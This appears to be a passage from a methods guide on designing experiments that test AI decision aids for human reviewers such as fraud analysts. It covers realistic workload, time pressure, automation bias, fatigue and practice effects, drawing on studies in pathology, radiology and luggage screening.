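The profile describes the current job, but an experiment should inform a decision about the job as it will be with the AI aid in use. The two jobs can differ a good deal when the aid also selects which cases people see.

Suppose the team above receives 180 cases an hour, of which 27 (15%) are fraudulent. A new fraud model would approve 60 of these cases automatically, including 3 frauds, and show analysts a score for the remaining 120. Those 120 contain 24 frauds, so the base rate of fraud among the cases analysts see would rise from 15% to 20%. The 60 automatically approved cases are mostly easy and would have taken analysts 30 seconds each. Without them, the average handling time would rise from 54 to 66 seconds, ignoring any effect of the score on analysts' speed. Arrivals would therefore fall by a third, but utilisation would fall only from 0.90 to 0.73.

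An experiment built on last month's queue would therefore have the wrong pace, base rate and difficulty. The designer can instead run the new model on past cases and draw the test set from those it would have sent to analysts. Some cases will reach analysts regardless of the model. In the fraud experiments, for example, 6.2% of the transactions in the dataset had scores outside the review band, but the merchant's own rules had flagged them.

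Staffing is harder to forecast because it depends on what managers do with the time saved. If the employer moved one of the three analysts elsewhere, the remaining two would have a utilisation of 1.10 and the backlog would grow without limit. The designer should ask what the employer intends. If the answer is uncertain, it makes sense to plan for more than one pace.

### When a difference from live work biases the result

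A formula shows when an unrealistic pace damages relative validity. Let D(w) be the effect of an AI aid at workload w: the average result with the aid minus the average result without it, when both groups work at w. A study estimates D(study), while the employer wants to know D(live). The error that comes from the difference in workload is:

Error = D(study) − D(live)

The error is zero if the workload changes accuracy equally in both arms. If it changes accuracy by different amounts, workload and aid interact, and the difference between the two changes remains in the result.

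Here is an invented case in which analysts have 60 seconds per case in the study and 30 in live work.

| Time per case | Accuracy without aid | Accuracy with aid | Effect of aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds (study) | 90% | 91% | 1 point |
| 30 seconds (live) | 84% | 89% | 5 points |

If working faster lowers accuracy by six points for unaided analysts but only two for those with the aid, a study run at a slower pace than the live job would underestimate the aid's benefit by four points. An employer who needed a gain of at least two points to cover the cost of the aid could then wrongly reject it. A study could also overestimate the benefit, for example if the aid gave a long explanation that helped only analysts with time to read it. Without data at the live pace, the designer often cannot tell whether the study's estimate is too high or too low.

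An interaction can arise without any change in how well people decide. Zeimarani and colleagues compared two rules for choosing which transfers analysts see. One flagged everything above a fixed score and blocked the highest-scoring transfers. The other became more selective as the queue lengthened. With six simulated analysts, 12% of the money at stake was lost to fraud under the fixed rule and 22% under the queue-aware rule. With three, the losses were practically equal, at 32% and 31%. The analysts were equally fast and accurate in every condition, so the fixed rule's advantage disappeared because the smaller team could not reach its alerts in time. An experiment that gave analysts a batch of alerts with no deadline would have missed this effect.

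### Testing whether pace matters

A researcher can test directly whether pace changes the effect of an aid by using a two-by-two design, in which analysts work with and without the aid at both the study pace and the live pace. The researcher calculates the aid's effect at each pace and subtracts one from the other. This difference is the interaction, which in the example above is 5 − 1, or 4 points.

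Estimating this interaction takes much more data than estimating the average effect of the aid. Suppose researchers spread N decisions equally over the four combinations, and the results vary by a standard deviation σ within each. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) shows that the average effect, which is the difference between two halves of the data, has a standard error of 2σ/√N. The interaction is calculated from four quarters of the data, each with its own chance error, and has a standard error of 4σ/√N. Halving a standard error takes four times the data, so detecting an interaction as large as the average effect requires about four times the sample, and detecting one half as large requires 16 times.

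In the invented example, the average effect is 3 points and the interaction is 4, so detecting the interaction takes 2.25 times as many decisions. For an 80% chance of detecting each at the usual 5% threshold, the researchers would need about 3,500 decisions for the average effect and 7,900 for the interaction. The first number is about the total for all seven arms of the 2022 fraud experiment, and the second would take about 99 hours of analysts' time. Both estimates are based on independent decisions, and decisions from only a handful of analysts are not really independent.

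MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial with simulations, argues that interactions are in principle as easy to detect as main effects. The disagreement is about what counts as equal size. The tutorial gives the interaction and the main effects equal coefficients in a standardised regression. In a two-by-two design, this means that the aid's effects at the two paces differ by twice its average effect. An aid that adds nothing at one pace and six points at the other fits this description, and the formulas above also give equal sample sizes for detecting its interaction and main effect. For an aid that helps at both paces, the larger sample is safer.

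In the same simulations, when each participant worked under both levels of one factor, such as with and without the aid, power to detect the interaction rose as much as power to detect that factor's effect. Researchers can therefore assign different analysts to different paces and have each work with and without the aid, so that nobody has to switch between fast and slow sessions. However, the simulated participants differed only in their general level of performance. If real analysts also differ in how much they benefit from the aid, two or three at each pace will not be enough to separate the effect of pace from those differences.

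Small studies tend to miss interactions or overstate them. With enough data for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, researchers have only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size, and when they do detect it, they overestimate it more than threefold on average. They may also find a significant effect at one pace but not at the other, and conclude that pace matters. This does not follow, according to the research methods blog Data Colada, because the two effects may not differ significantly from each other. Data Colada calculates that testing whether an effect from an earlier study shrinks by 70% under new conditions takes eight times the original sample, or 800 people if the first study had 100.

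When Zeimarani and colleagues tried several team sizes, the queue-aware rule appeared to beat the fixed one by 4.6 points with four analysts. To check this reversal, they set a criterion for confirming it and ran ten new simulations. The advantage fell to 1.7 points, with an interval that included zero, and they reported the reversal as unconfirmed.

Researchers often don't need to estimate the interaction. If they know the live pace and can reproduce it, they should run both arms at that pace and estimate D(live) directly. Splitting the same number of decisions between two paces would make the standard error of D(live) about 41% larger. The two-by-two design is worth using when a team wants to know whether it can use cheaper, relaxed studies in future, or when the future pace is uncertain or varies a lot. For instance, if the aid added 1 point in calm hours and 5 in busy ones, and 30% of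 cases arrived in busy hours, the overall gain would be 2.2 points.

### Several differences at once

Pace is only one of the differences between a study and live work, and few teams could vary them all. Statisticians have studied the general problem as external validity, which is how far a result holds beyond the experiment that produced it. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) uses a distinction from earlier work by Egami and Hartman between X-validity, which concerns differences in the people or other units studied, and C-validity, which concerns differences in context that change the effect itself.

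Researchers can often correct for the first kind by reweighting. If an aid helps novices more than experts and the study has too many novices, they can weight each group by its share of the live workforce, provided the effect within each group carries over to live work. They cannot reweight for pace if every participant worked at the same pace. Adding participants at that pace would make D(study) more precise but would not show the aid's effect at any other pace.

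If a second setting differs from the first in several ways, comparing the two does not by itself show how much each difference changes the aid's effect. Boyarsky and colleagues give an example with two sites and two features of context, both absent at the first site and both present at the second. Suppose the features are a fast pace and real consequences for mistakes, and the aid's effect is 1.2 points larger where both are present. The two features together add 1.2 points, but the data are consistent with any split between them. If the researchers assume that neither feature changes the effect by more than 1 point, each must add between 0.2 and 1 point. The two fraud experiments have the same problem, but they differ in more features.

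The designer can use this method to decide which differences matter by estimating the most each one could plausibly change the aid's effect, in either direction. Suppose these limits are 3 points for pace, 1 for the lack of feedback and 1 for the lack of consequences, and that the shifts simply add up. With a measured gain of 6 points, the live gain could be anywhere from 1 to 11, so the aid still helps. With a measured gain of 3, the range is −2 to 8, and the employer does not know whether to adopt the aid. The designer should then spend the money on matching the live pace, which would narrow the range to between 1 and 5, whereas adding feedback would narrow it only to between −1 and 7.

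These limits are judgements, and someone with a stake in the aid could choose limits that suit them. Boyarsky and colleagues recommend introducing such assumptions one at a time and reporting how each changes the range. Writing the assumptions down before the results come in would be a further safeguard. Which differences matter also depends on the question. An employer deciding whether to adopt an aid may need to know only that the gain is positive, but one deciding how many analysts to employ needs a fairly exact figure and can tolerate fewer differences between the experiment and the live job.

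### What to report

Readers can make these judgements themselves if the report prints the live values beside the study values. The report should distinguish measurements from forecasts and explain how each mismatch might change the difference between arms. The table below gives both sets of values for the invented team of three and its new fraud model. The study matches the live base rate and nearly matches the pace, so the main gaps are interruptions, feedback and consequences. Handling times exclude any effect of the model's score.

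| Feature | Live now (measured) | Live with new model (forecast) | Study (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per analyst per hour | 60 | 40 | 40, as 80 in a two-hour session |
| Handling time: median, mean, 90th percentile | 45, 54, 97 s | 55, 66, 119 s | 58, 69, 124 s |
| Utilisation | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Utilisation in busiest hour | 0.98 | 0.80 | No busy period |
| Backlog | Visible, changes constantly | Visible, shorter | Counter of cases left |
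| Deadline per case | 2 hours | 2 hours | End of session |
| Interruptions per hour | 3 | 3 | None |
| Base rate | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Options | Approve, decline, escalate | Same | Same |
| Tools | Case screen, web search | Same, plus score | Case screen; score in one arm |
| Feedback | Weekly list of errors | Same | None |
| Performance target | Set by manager, changes weekly | Same | Usual target, fixed |
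| Result of a mistake | Merchant or customer loses money | Same | None |

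## Setting the pace: time pressure and stress

A light schedule, such as the one a fraud analyst noticed in the 2022 experiment, changes at least four things at once: how long the analyst can spend on a case, how many cases are waiting, how stressed the analyst feels, and whether the analyst worries about falling behind. These usually change together in live work, but an experimenter can change one without the others. A countdown on each case limits time without creating a backlog, and a long queue may not worry the analyst if the employer expects the night shift to clear it.

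### Four effects of a light schedule

Time per case has the most direct effect. An analyst reviewing a purchase looks at a few fields first, perhaps the addresses and the card's history, and then decides whether to look further. When time is short, the analyst skips the later checks. Accuracy suffers little if those checks rarely change the answer, but a good deal if they are the only way to catch some kinds of fraud. Time pressure should favour a score over an explanation, which takes longer to check. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) describes how time pressure could also make advice more influential. People who see a recommendation first may start from it and adjust as they examine the evidence. If they run out of time, they stop adjusting too early and end up close to the recommendation, whether or not it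 is right. An analyst who runs out of time may also escalate the case if that takes less effort than deciding.

When there is a backlog, every extra minute spent on one case keeps others waiting. Analysts might clear the easy cases at a glance to save time for the hard or expensive ones, or they might check every case less carefully and simply follow the score. As the queue shrinks they can go back to checking properly, so the same analyst may treat two identical transactions differently at ten o'clock and at noon. Whether a backlog leads analysts to escalate more or fewer cases will depend partly on how busy the senior analysts are.

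Two analysts with the same queue may feel very different levels of stress. Swaroop and colleagues cite research in which stress narrowed people's perception and reduced their vigilance and working memory. A stressed fraud analyst might forget the shipping address while scrolling to the card history, or overlook an odd detail outside the usual fields. Decisions could then get worse even if the analyst spent as long on each case as before. An analyst who struggles to remember the evidence may rely on the AI aid, or escalate the case to avoid deciding. Swaroop and colleagues also mention work by Byrne and others, in which people high in neuroticism or agreeableness did much worse under time or social pressure. In an experiment with three analysts, one such person could account for most of an apparent effect of pace.

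Fear of falling behind is a worry about later consequences, such as a missed target or a message from the manager. An analyst can feel it even with an empty queue if they are still ten cases short for the day. That analyst has a reason to hurry through easy approvals, avoid difficult cases and skip checks that nobody will miss. Following the aid may also seem safer, since a mistake is easier to defend if it agrees with the score. Escalating is a quick way to catch up if escalated cases count towards the target, but if they don't, analysts are more likely to guess. The fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they tried to be as fast and precise as possible, but without a target they had to decide for themselves how much speed mattered.

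### Too little work

An easy schedule can either lower or raise accuracy. If cases arrive slowly, analysts' attention may drift during the wait, and they may miss a weak sign of fraud in the next case or accept the score without much thought. Other analysts may use the time for extra checks. A designer therefore can't assume that participants in a relaxed study will perform better than they would in live work.

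Waiting for work also differs from working slowly. On a live queue with a utilisation of 0.45, an analyst working at the usual speed would be idle for 33 minutes of every hour. An analyst given the same workload in a single batch can spread it over the whole session or finish early, and never has to wait for a case. To test whether idle time harms decisions, a researcher would need an arm with real gaps between cases, and could then compare the first decision after a long gap with those that follow. The question matters most for jobs with long quiet spells, such as monitoring security alerts overnight. Studies of such jobs should include these spells, even though a brisker session would hold people's attention better.

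### Experiments with time limits and AI aids

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) deserves the most weight because its participants were professionals. Twenty-eight pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each participant judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI estimate. In both rounds, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

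Without the AI, the countdown raised the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points (one-sided p = 0.045). With the AI, the error rose from 11.7 to 12.2. The AI reduced error by 1.8 points without the countdown and by 3.1 points with it. The difference between these reductions was far from significant (interaction p = 0.46), but if it is real, a study without time pressure would understate the benefit of the aid.

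To measure automation bias, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which matters for DNA sequencing. They counted the cases in which a participant's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the threshold but moved to the wrong side after the participant saw a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it (about 7% each). These matching figures don't rule out an effect of the countdown, because the true difference could be as large as about 4 percentage points in either direction, even if the assessments are treated as independent.

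In those few cases, the average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, and Rosbach and colleagues concluded that time pressure made automation bias more severe. This conclusion is tentative because there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely, giving a rough 95% interval for the difference of −4 to 21 points.

The evidence that participants moved further towards the AI's estimates is stronger. On a scale from 0 (keeping one's own estimate) to 1 (adopting the AI's), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown (p = 0.017). However, a pathologist who ignored the AI would still score above 0 by giving a different estimate the second time, and the score would rise if haste made the estimates less consistent. Another round without the AI would have shown how much of the movement was ordinary variation. Reliance was also 0.06 lower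 for each step up a four-step scale of professional experience, a difference as large as the effect of the countdown, which suggests caution about results from novices.

Swaroop and colleagues recruited online workers to solve puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying written rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but weaker one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the rest of the time. Participants under time pressure saw one timer with the time left in the shift and another with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, which they could exceed.

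In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who saw the advice before deciding went along with weak or wrong recommendations 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, not a significant difference (p = 0.13). The timers did speed people up. People without AI took 63 seconds per puzzle when untimed and 41 when timed, while people who saw advice first took 48 and 39. The time saved by the AI therefore shrank from 15 seconds to 2, although both figures are imprecise. The time saved by the fraud score could shrink in the same way.

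Participants who had worked under timers stayed fast in later untimed blocks. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 316 people had timers either throughout a 20-minute session or not at all. This time, people who saw advice first followed weak or wrong recommendations significantly more often under pressure (p = 0.008). With timers, they were also faster than people who had to answer before seeing the advice, but without timers the two groups took about the same time. An untimed study would not have shown this difference in speed. The carry-over in the first experiment is also a good reason to assign each analyst to only one pace.

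In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) had 129 online participants judge whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated recognition system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. The reported averages imply that the system raised accuracy from 62.8% to 77.6% after a 2-second view and from 67.6% to 79.8% after a 10-second view. The gain was significantly larger under time pressure, by 2.6 percentage points.

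Participants changed their answer in 17.7% of trials after viewing the faces for 2 seconds and in 14.8% after 10 seconds. Hua and colleagues point out that people who had seen the faces only briefly made more mistakes and so disagreed more often with an accurate system, so the higher rate need not mean that they relied on it more. For every 100 initial mistakes, there were about 48 changes after 2 seconds and 46 after 10. When the system was wrong, its answer lowered accuracy at every viewing time. The drop was not significantly larger after the shortest viewing time, but each condition had only two such trials, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. The time limit applied to viewing the faces and not to answering, so participants had less evidence but may not have felt hurried.

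*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) reports an experiment in which 45 novices searched X-ray images of bags for guns and knives by moving a small window over each image. They were right 83.7% of the time when they had 5 seconds per image and 90.4% when they had 10. Giving participants an aid did not change this effect. They had little reason to depend on it, because it was right for 85% of images, while unaided participants were right for 88%.

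The movements of the window also showed that, under the shorter limit, people uncovered less of the bags that contained no weapon before giving up. They were also 4.8 points more accurate when a weapon lay where weapons usually appeared than when it lay elsewhere, whereas with 10 seconds its position made no difference to accuracy. Hurried fraud analysts may similarly concentrate on the fields where fraud usually shows, which would make them worse at catching unfamiliar kinds of fraud.

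| Experiment | Participants | Time pressure | Effect of pressure on use of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology professionals | 10-second countdown or none | Estimates moved further towards the AI's; wrong advice accepted equally often |
| Swaroop and colleagues, first | 159 online workers | Timers in alternate blocks | No significant rise in following poor advice |
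| Swaroop and colleagues, second | 316 online workers | Timers throughout or none | Poor advice followed more often when it came first |
| Hua and colleagues | 129 online participants | 2, 5 or 10 seconds' viewing | More changes of answer; no significant rise in accepting errors |
| Rieger and colleagues | 45 novices | 5 or 10 seconds | No sign of greater dependence |

### Why the results disagree

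Time pressure could make people accept wrong advice more often, move further towards advice in general, or ignore the aid. The evidence that they accept wrong advice more often comes mainly from online workers solving puzzles, and the evidence that they move further towards advice comes from the pathologists. Other experiments indicate that people sometimes use the aid less. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time for studying a case from the time for making a final decision. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer for the final decision. They tended to stick to their first answers, and presumably needed time to reconsider them. The effect of having longer to study the case depended on the task.

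These results suggest that the effect of time pressure depends on which part of the work it shortens. People with too little time to examine the evidence have a weak opinion and may defer to the aid, while people who have already formed an opinion but have too little time to consider the advice may keep their own view. The effect can also depend on whether the advice comes before or after the person examines the evidence. Rosbach and colleagues cite luggage-screening experiments in which participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds per image and relied less on automation when time was short. When the advice came first, the shorter limit hurt performance with or without the aid. When the advice came after participants had inspected the bag, the shorter limit hurt only those working without the aid.

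The quality of the aid probably explains some of the disagreement too. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, an experiment on spotting targets with a simulated drone, found that people under time pressure depended more on the aid, and that this helped them when the aid was highly reliable. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, people in that earlier research who had enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hua and colleagues report that in Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, which used a simulated medical search task, a highly reliable aid offset the harm from time pressure. Relying more on an aid is therefore not always a mistake, and a study should report separately how often people follow correct and incorrect advice.

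None of these experiments varied the workload of working fraud analysts. The experiments by Jesus and colleagues and by Amarasinghe and colleagues used working analysts but did not vary the pace, and Zeimarani and colleagues varied the workload of simulated analysts. The effect of pressure on escalation is especially uncertain, because the pathologists, puzzle solvers, face matchers and luggage screeners could not pass a case to somebody else.

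### Ways to impose a pace

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pressure in clinical practice usually comes from the number of cases rather than a fixed countdown, so their participants may not have behaved as they would at work. Experimenters have several other ways to create time pressure, which reproduce different parts of the job.

| Method | What it reproduces | How it can misfire |
|---|---|---|
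| Countdown on each case | A short time to decide | Cuts off hard cases and wastes time saved on easy ones |
| Visible queue with replayed arrivals | Backlog, busy spells and quiet spells | Gives the wrong pressure if one participant replaces a team |
| Quota for the shift | A target, and worry about missing it | Encourages people to pick easy cases or rush at the end |
| Secondary task | Interruptions and divided attention | Adds a skill that the live job does not require |

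A countdown on each case is easy to program and gives everyone the same limit, but it takes away the analyst's main way of coping with pressure, which is saving time on easy cases to spend on hard ones. Suppose eight of ten cases need 30 seconds each and two need 105. An analyst who can divide the time freely will finish all ten in 450 seconds, an average of 45. With a 45-second countdown, the same analyst has to abandon both hard cases before they are half done, and cannot use the 15 seconds left over from each easy one.

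Handling times in live work vary widely, so a countdown set at the average will interrupt many cases. The invented fraud team in the previous section has a forecast mean of 66 seconds and a median of 55. If its handling times follow the usual skewed (lognormal) distribution, a 66-second countdown would cut off 38% of cases. It would also lower the mean to about 50 seconds even if nobody hurried, so the study would run faster than the live work.

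The designer also has to decide what happens when time runs out. Rieger and colleagues told participants that a late answer would count as "no weapon". Some of the extra misses under the shorter limit may therefore have been bags that participants had not finished searching, which would also make participants look more reluctant to report a weapon than they were. Swaroop and colleagues avoided this problem by letting participants continue after the timer reached zero. A strict countdown makes sense when the live system has one, and the study should then copy its length and default decision.

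A visible queue comes closest to the usual pressure of live work. The experimenter releases past cases at the intervals recorded during an actual shift, including the lulls and clusters. The session should open with the backlog that analysts normally find, or the first part will be too calm. Every arm should receive the same sequence of arrivals, but the experimenter should let the backlogs differ. If an aid speeds people up, their queue will shrink and they will have more time for later cases, as they would in live work. It is also better to assign whole sessions to an arm than to mix aided and unaided cases in one queue, because time saved on the aided cases would also benefit the unaided ones.

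Testing one person at a time can make cases wait longer than they would with a team. In the invented example, three analysts share 120 arrivals an hour and a case waits about 45 seconds on average. If a lone participant receives a third of those arrivals, utilisation stays at 0.73, but the average wait rises to about three minutes because no colleague can take a case when the participant gets stuck. The experimenter can simulate the colleagues with software that takes cases from the shared queue after intervals drawn from the logs. Testing the whole team together is more realistic still, but one quick analyst relieves the pressure on everybody, so the researchers must treat the session rather than the individual decision as the unit of analysis.

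A replayed queue can also change tempo. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues altered the time requirements near the end of a simulated mission in which participants matched missiles to targets. Participants then used the automation significantly more often, but there was no significant change in how they approached the problem. A merchant that expects a holiday rush could add a busy final hour to the queue to see whether analysts only use the aid more or start to work differently.

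A quota, such as 80 cases in two hours, lets analysts divide their own time but makes it possible to fall behind. Hua and colleagues mention a comparable target in passport control, where staff have 40 to 70 seconds for each passenger. If analysts don't choose their own cases at work, the experimenter can fix the order to stop participants from picking the easy ones. Escalated cases should count towards the quota only if the employer counts them. If cases don't arrive over the course of the session, a quota leaves out the busy and quiet spells of live work, and people who reach it early may relax.

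A secondary task takes up attention without necessarily reducing the time for each case. A reasonable choice for fraud analysts would be answering messages from colleagues at the rate found in the live logs. Counting tones through headphones would also occupy them, but they would have to learn the task, and some would neglect the fraud cases to do well on it. Much of the research on automation bias has used several tasks at once, though Rosbach and colleagues note that the bias also appears when people have only one. If analysts do little else while reviewing live cases, a second task would not make the experiment more realistic.

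For a job like fraud review, a replayed queue with the employer's usual target and the normal number of interruptions seems the best choice. If that is too expensive, a quota set at the live rate is cheap and probably distorts behaviour less than a countdown.

### Piloting the pace

Participants may not work at their usual speed even when the right number of cases arrive, so the experimenter should test the pace before the main study. This test should compare participants' handling times with those logged in live work, using the analysts' current tools, because there are no live times for an aid that is not yet in use. If the new model will change which cases reach analysts, the target handling time should come from the logged times for the past cases in the test set.

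Suppose those cases have a median handling time of 55 seconds in the logs, after subtracting interruptions. In a first pilot, analysts receive 80 cases as a batch with no target, and the median is 74 seconds. In a second pilot, the experimenter replaces the batch with a replayed queue at the live rate of 40 cases an hour, and the median falls to 63 seconds. Analysts still answer two questions about their confidence after every decision, which breaks their rhythm, so in a third pilot the experimenter asks the questions for only one case in ten. The median is then 56 seconds, close enough to the logged time to go ahead with the experiment.

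The experimenter in this example did not speed up arrivals beyond the live rate. Doing so would also have lowered the median, but by making people hurry to compensate for an awkward procedure. Participants who are too slow at the live rate may be held up by an unfamiliar screen, extra questions or the unusual care they take because someone is watching. Removing these causes is better than adding pressure that the job doesn't have.

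A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the median handling time. With times as variable as those in the example, 60 independent decisions would estimate the median to within about 20%, and 240 to within about 10%. At 40 cases an hour, 240 decisions take six hours of analysts' time. Comparing each analyst's pilot times with their own logs is more informative than comparing group medians, because one unusually quick participant could make a relaxed session look realistic.

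A countdown can produce the right median time while cutting off every long investigation, so the 90th percentile should also be close to its live value (119 seconds in the example). The escalation rate should match too, because analysts can keep up the pace by escalating more than usual instead of doing the same work.

Once the pace is right, the experimenter should fix the arrivals for all arms before looking at anyone's accuracy with the new aid. Otherwise, the experimenter could easily choose the pace that makes the aid look best. Handling time in the aided arm should be free to differ, because adjusting that arm to the same median would remove the time saving the study is meant to measure.

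## Setting the length of the study: fatigue, practice and feedback

A two-hour session is very different from a month of live work, even if the analyst reviews 80 cases at exactly the live pace. The analyst doesn't reach the seventh hour of a shift, is still getting used to a new screen, has seen the AI aid fail too few times to know when to doubt it, and hasn't heard from a manager about recent mistakes. These differences can bias the results in different directions. Analysts may look better than they are at work because the study ends before they tire, and the aid may look worse than it is because they haven't yet learned to use it.

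### Fatigue within a session

Concern about fatigue in repetitive search began in the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*). Psychologists later found the same decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many laboratory tasks, and regulators introduced breaks for airport baggage screeners and for staff who check cervical samples. Breast screening is a good test of whether the decline happens in live work, because screening programmes record each decision and later learn which women had cancer.

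The laboratory evidence in radiology comes from *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014), which reanalysed six studies as five datasets. Qualified readers had looked for lung nodules, broken bones or breast cancer in sessions of 27 to 100 cases. The sets were enriched, with a higher share of abnormal cases (41% to 76%) than live work has. Readers sped up over the session by 9% to 23% in the four datasets with timings. In the sessions of 100 cases, they also missed more abnormalities as they went on. This increase was largest in a study of CT scans that scrolled at a fixed speed, so that readers could not slow down. In the shortest sessions, of 27 mammograms, readers caught more cancers towards the end. None of the original studies was designed to measure change over a session. In the bone study, everyone saw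 30 easier X-rays before 30 harder ones, so the analysis had to separate tiredness from difficulty.

In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) used live records from the Norwegian screening programme to relate each reading to its position in a batch. A batch ended when the radiologist paused for at least 15 minutes. Images were not randomly assigned to positions. Radiologists correctly flagged cancer in 7.2 per 1,000 readings at the first three positions but only 3.8 after the 66th. The researchers assumed that colleagues sometimes pointed out suspicious images, which a radiologist then opened first, so they left the first three positions out of their main analysis.

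Two readers examine every mammogram in England, usually in the same order, so if both tire, they are least alert for the same women. The CO-OPS trial, reported in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016), randomly assigned batches to be examined in the same order by both readers or in reverse by one of them. The trial involved 360 readers at 46 centres, and the median batch held 35 women. The 2024 paper used the same data but joined consecutive batches into sessions of up to 200 women without a 20-minute break.

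| Evidence | Size | Comparison | Positives caught | False alarms or women called back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory sets | Sessions of 27 to 100 cases | Start and end of session | From 41 points lower (CT scans) to 15 points higher (27 mammograms) | False alarms 3 to 27 points lower |
| Norwegian records | 2,937,312 readings, 148 radiologists | 10th and 150th case in batch | 88.6% and 85.9% of cancers | False alarms in 5.4% and 4.3% of readings |
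| CO-OPS, both readers together | 1,194,147 women, 37,688 batches | Opposite order and same order | Cancer found in 0.88% and 0.87% of women | 4.14% and 4.17% called back |
| CO-OPS, one reader | Same trial | 1st and 40th case in batch | No significant change | 6.4% and 4.6% called back |
| CO-OPS, longer sessions | 1,069,566 women | Start of session and 200th case | No significant change | 4.66% and 3.24% called back |

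### Why the fatigue results differ

The trial mainly tested a remedy for fatigue, so it is only indirect evidence about fatigue itself. The researchers had planned for one extra cancer detected per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% interval for the actual difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, so they can be fairly sure that reversing the order does not help that much. But the remedy could fail even if both readers tired, for example if they tended to miss different cancers anyway.

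The English and Norwegian results on single readers conflict less than they seem to. In the 2024 English analysis, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five further cases (interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over the 140 cases between the 10th and the 150th, that interval allows for a change between a 15% fall and a 2% rise. The Norwegian rate of correctly flagged cancers fell by 7.5% over the same stretch, from 4.0 to 3.7 per 1,000, well within the English range. The two analyses also counted misses differently. Backmann and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, whereas the 2024 analysis included cancers diagnosed within three years of screening.

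Readers in both countries worked faster and flagged fewer women as a session went on. At the Norwegian rates, 10,000 readings at the 150th position would produce 3 fewer correctly flagged cancers and 110 fewer false alarms than 10,000 at the 10th. This looks more like readers needing more evidence before calling a case positive (a stricter decision criterion) than losing the ability to see cancer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers call women back so readily at first that they miss few additional cancers when they become stricter. English readers also spent longer on each mammogram than Norwegian readers, which may have helped them avoid missing cancers as they sped up.

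Readers in a laboratory see far more abnormal images than they do at work, which changes what they expect, and no patient suffers if they miss one. The experimenter may also set the pace. The 2024 paper describes a study of 22 airport baggage screeners that found little sign of a decline over time at low or medium workloads, but a decline at high workloads. An experiment that runs faster or slower than live work may therefore show a different amount of fatigue.

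A study that stops after an hour or two also cannot show how analysts perform late in a long shift, even if their performance was steady throughout the study. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a comparison of preliminary and final reports on 8,062 images by ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies were about twice as common in the last two hours as earlier (2% against 1%). The review also describes an analysis of 2.9 million examinations that linked long shifts and late hours to more major discrepancies. Late cases may differ from early ones in ways other than the radiologist's fatigue.

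The shift in criterion may matter as much to an experiment's designer as tiredness does. English readers were most likely to call women back at the start of a session, so a study with sessions of 20 cases would sample only their most cautious period. An aid that mainly prevents false alarms would have more of them to prevent then than in live work, and the study would exaggerate its benefit. It is unknown whether fraud analysts also become less suspicious over a session, because neither fraud experiment reported results by a case's position in the session.

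### Practice with a new aid

In a short study, the time people spend learning to use an aid also counts against it. *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* tested software that retrieves scans similar to the one on the screen. Radiologists spent more time on research per case when they first used the software, and less in later sessions. The article cites an earlier study, by Haubold and others, in which similar software added 34% to the time per case during the first half of the cases and 7% during the second. Averaging the two halves would give a slowdown of about 20%, three times that of the second half. The slowdown from explanations in the fraud study might also have shrunk with practice, as one analyst predicted.

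Learning when to doubt an aid probably takes longer than learning to operate it. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists said that with continued use they learned which findings their chest X-ray system tended to get wrong, so they rechecked those and moved faster through the rest. Someone in their first hour with an aid can't be selective yet, so they have to check everything or risk missing errors.

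First impressions of an AI aid can be too favourable or too unfavourable. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code. After immediate use, 49.3% trusted it more and 16.9% trusted it less. After extended use, the figures were 39.4% and 36.6%, a significant shift (p = 0.03). In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), clinicians rated an AI assistant on five study days, and their ratings of the time it saved and the support it gave showed no significant trend. Only 10 of the 28 clinicians completed all five days, so the test would have detected only large changes, and people who liked the assistant may have been more willing to keep filling in the diary.

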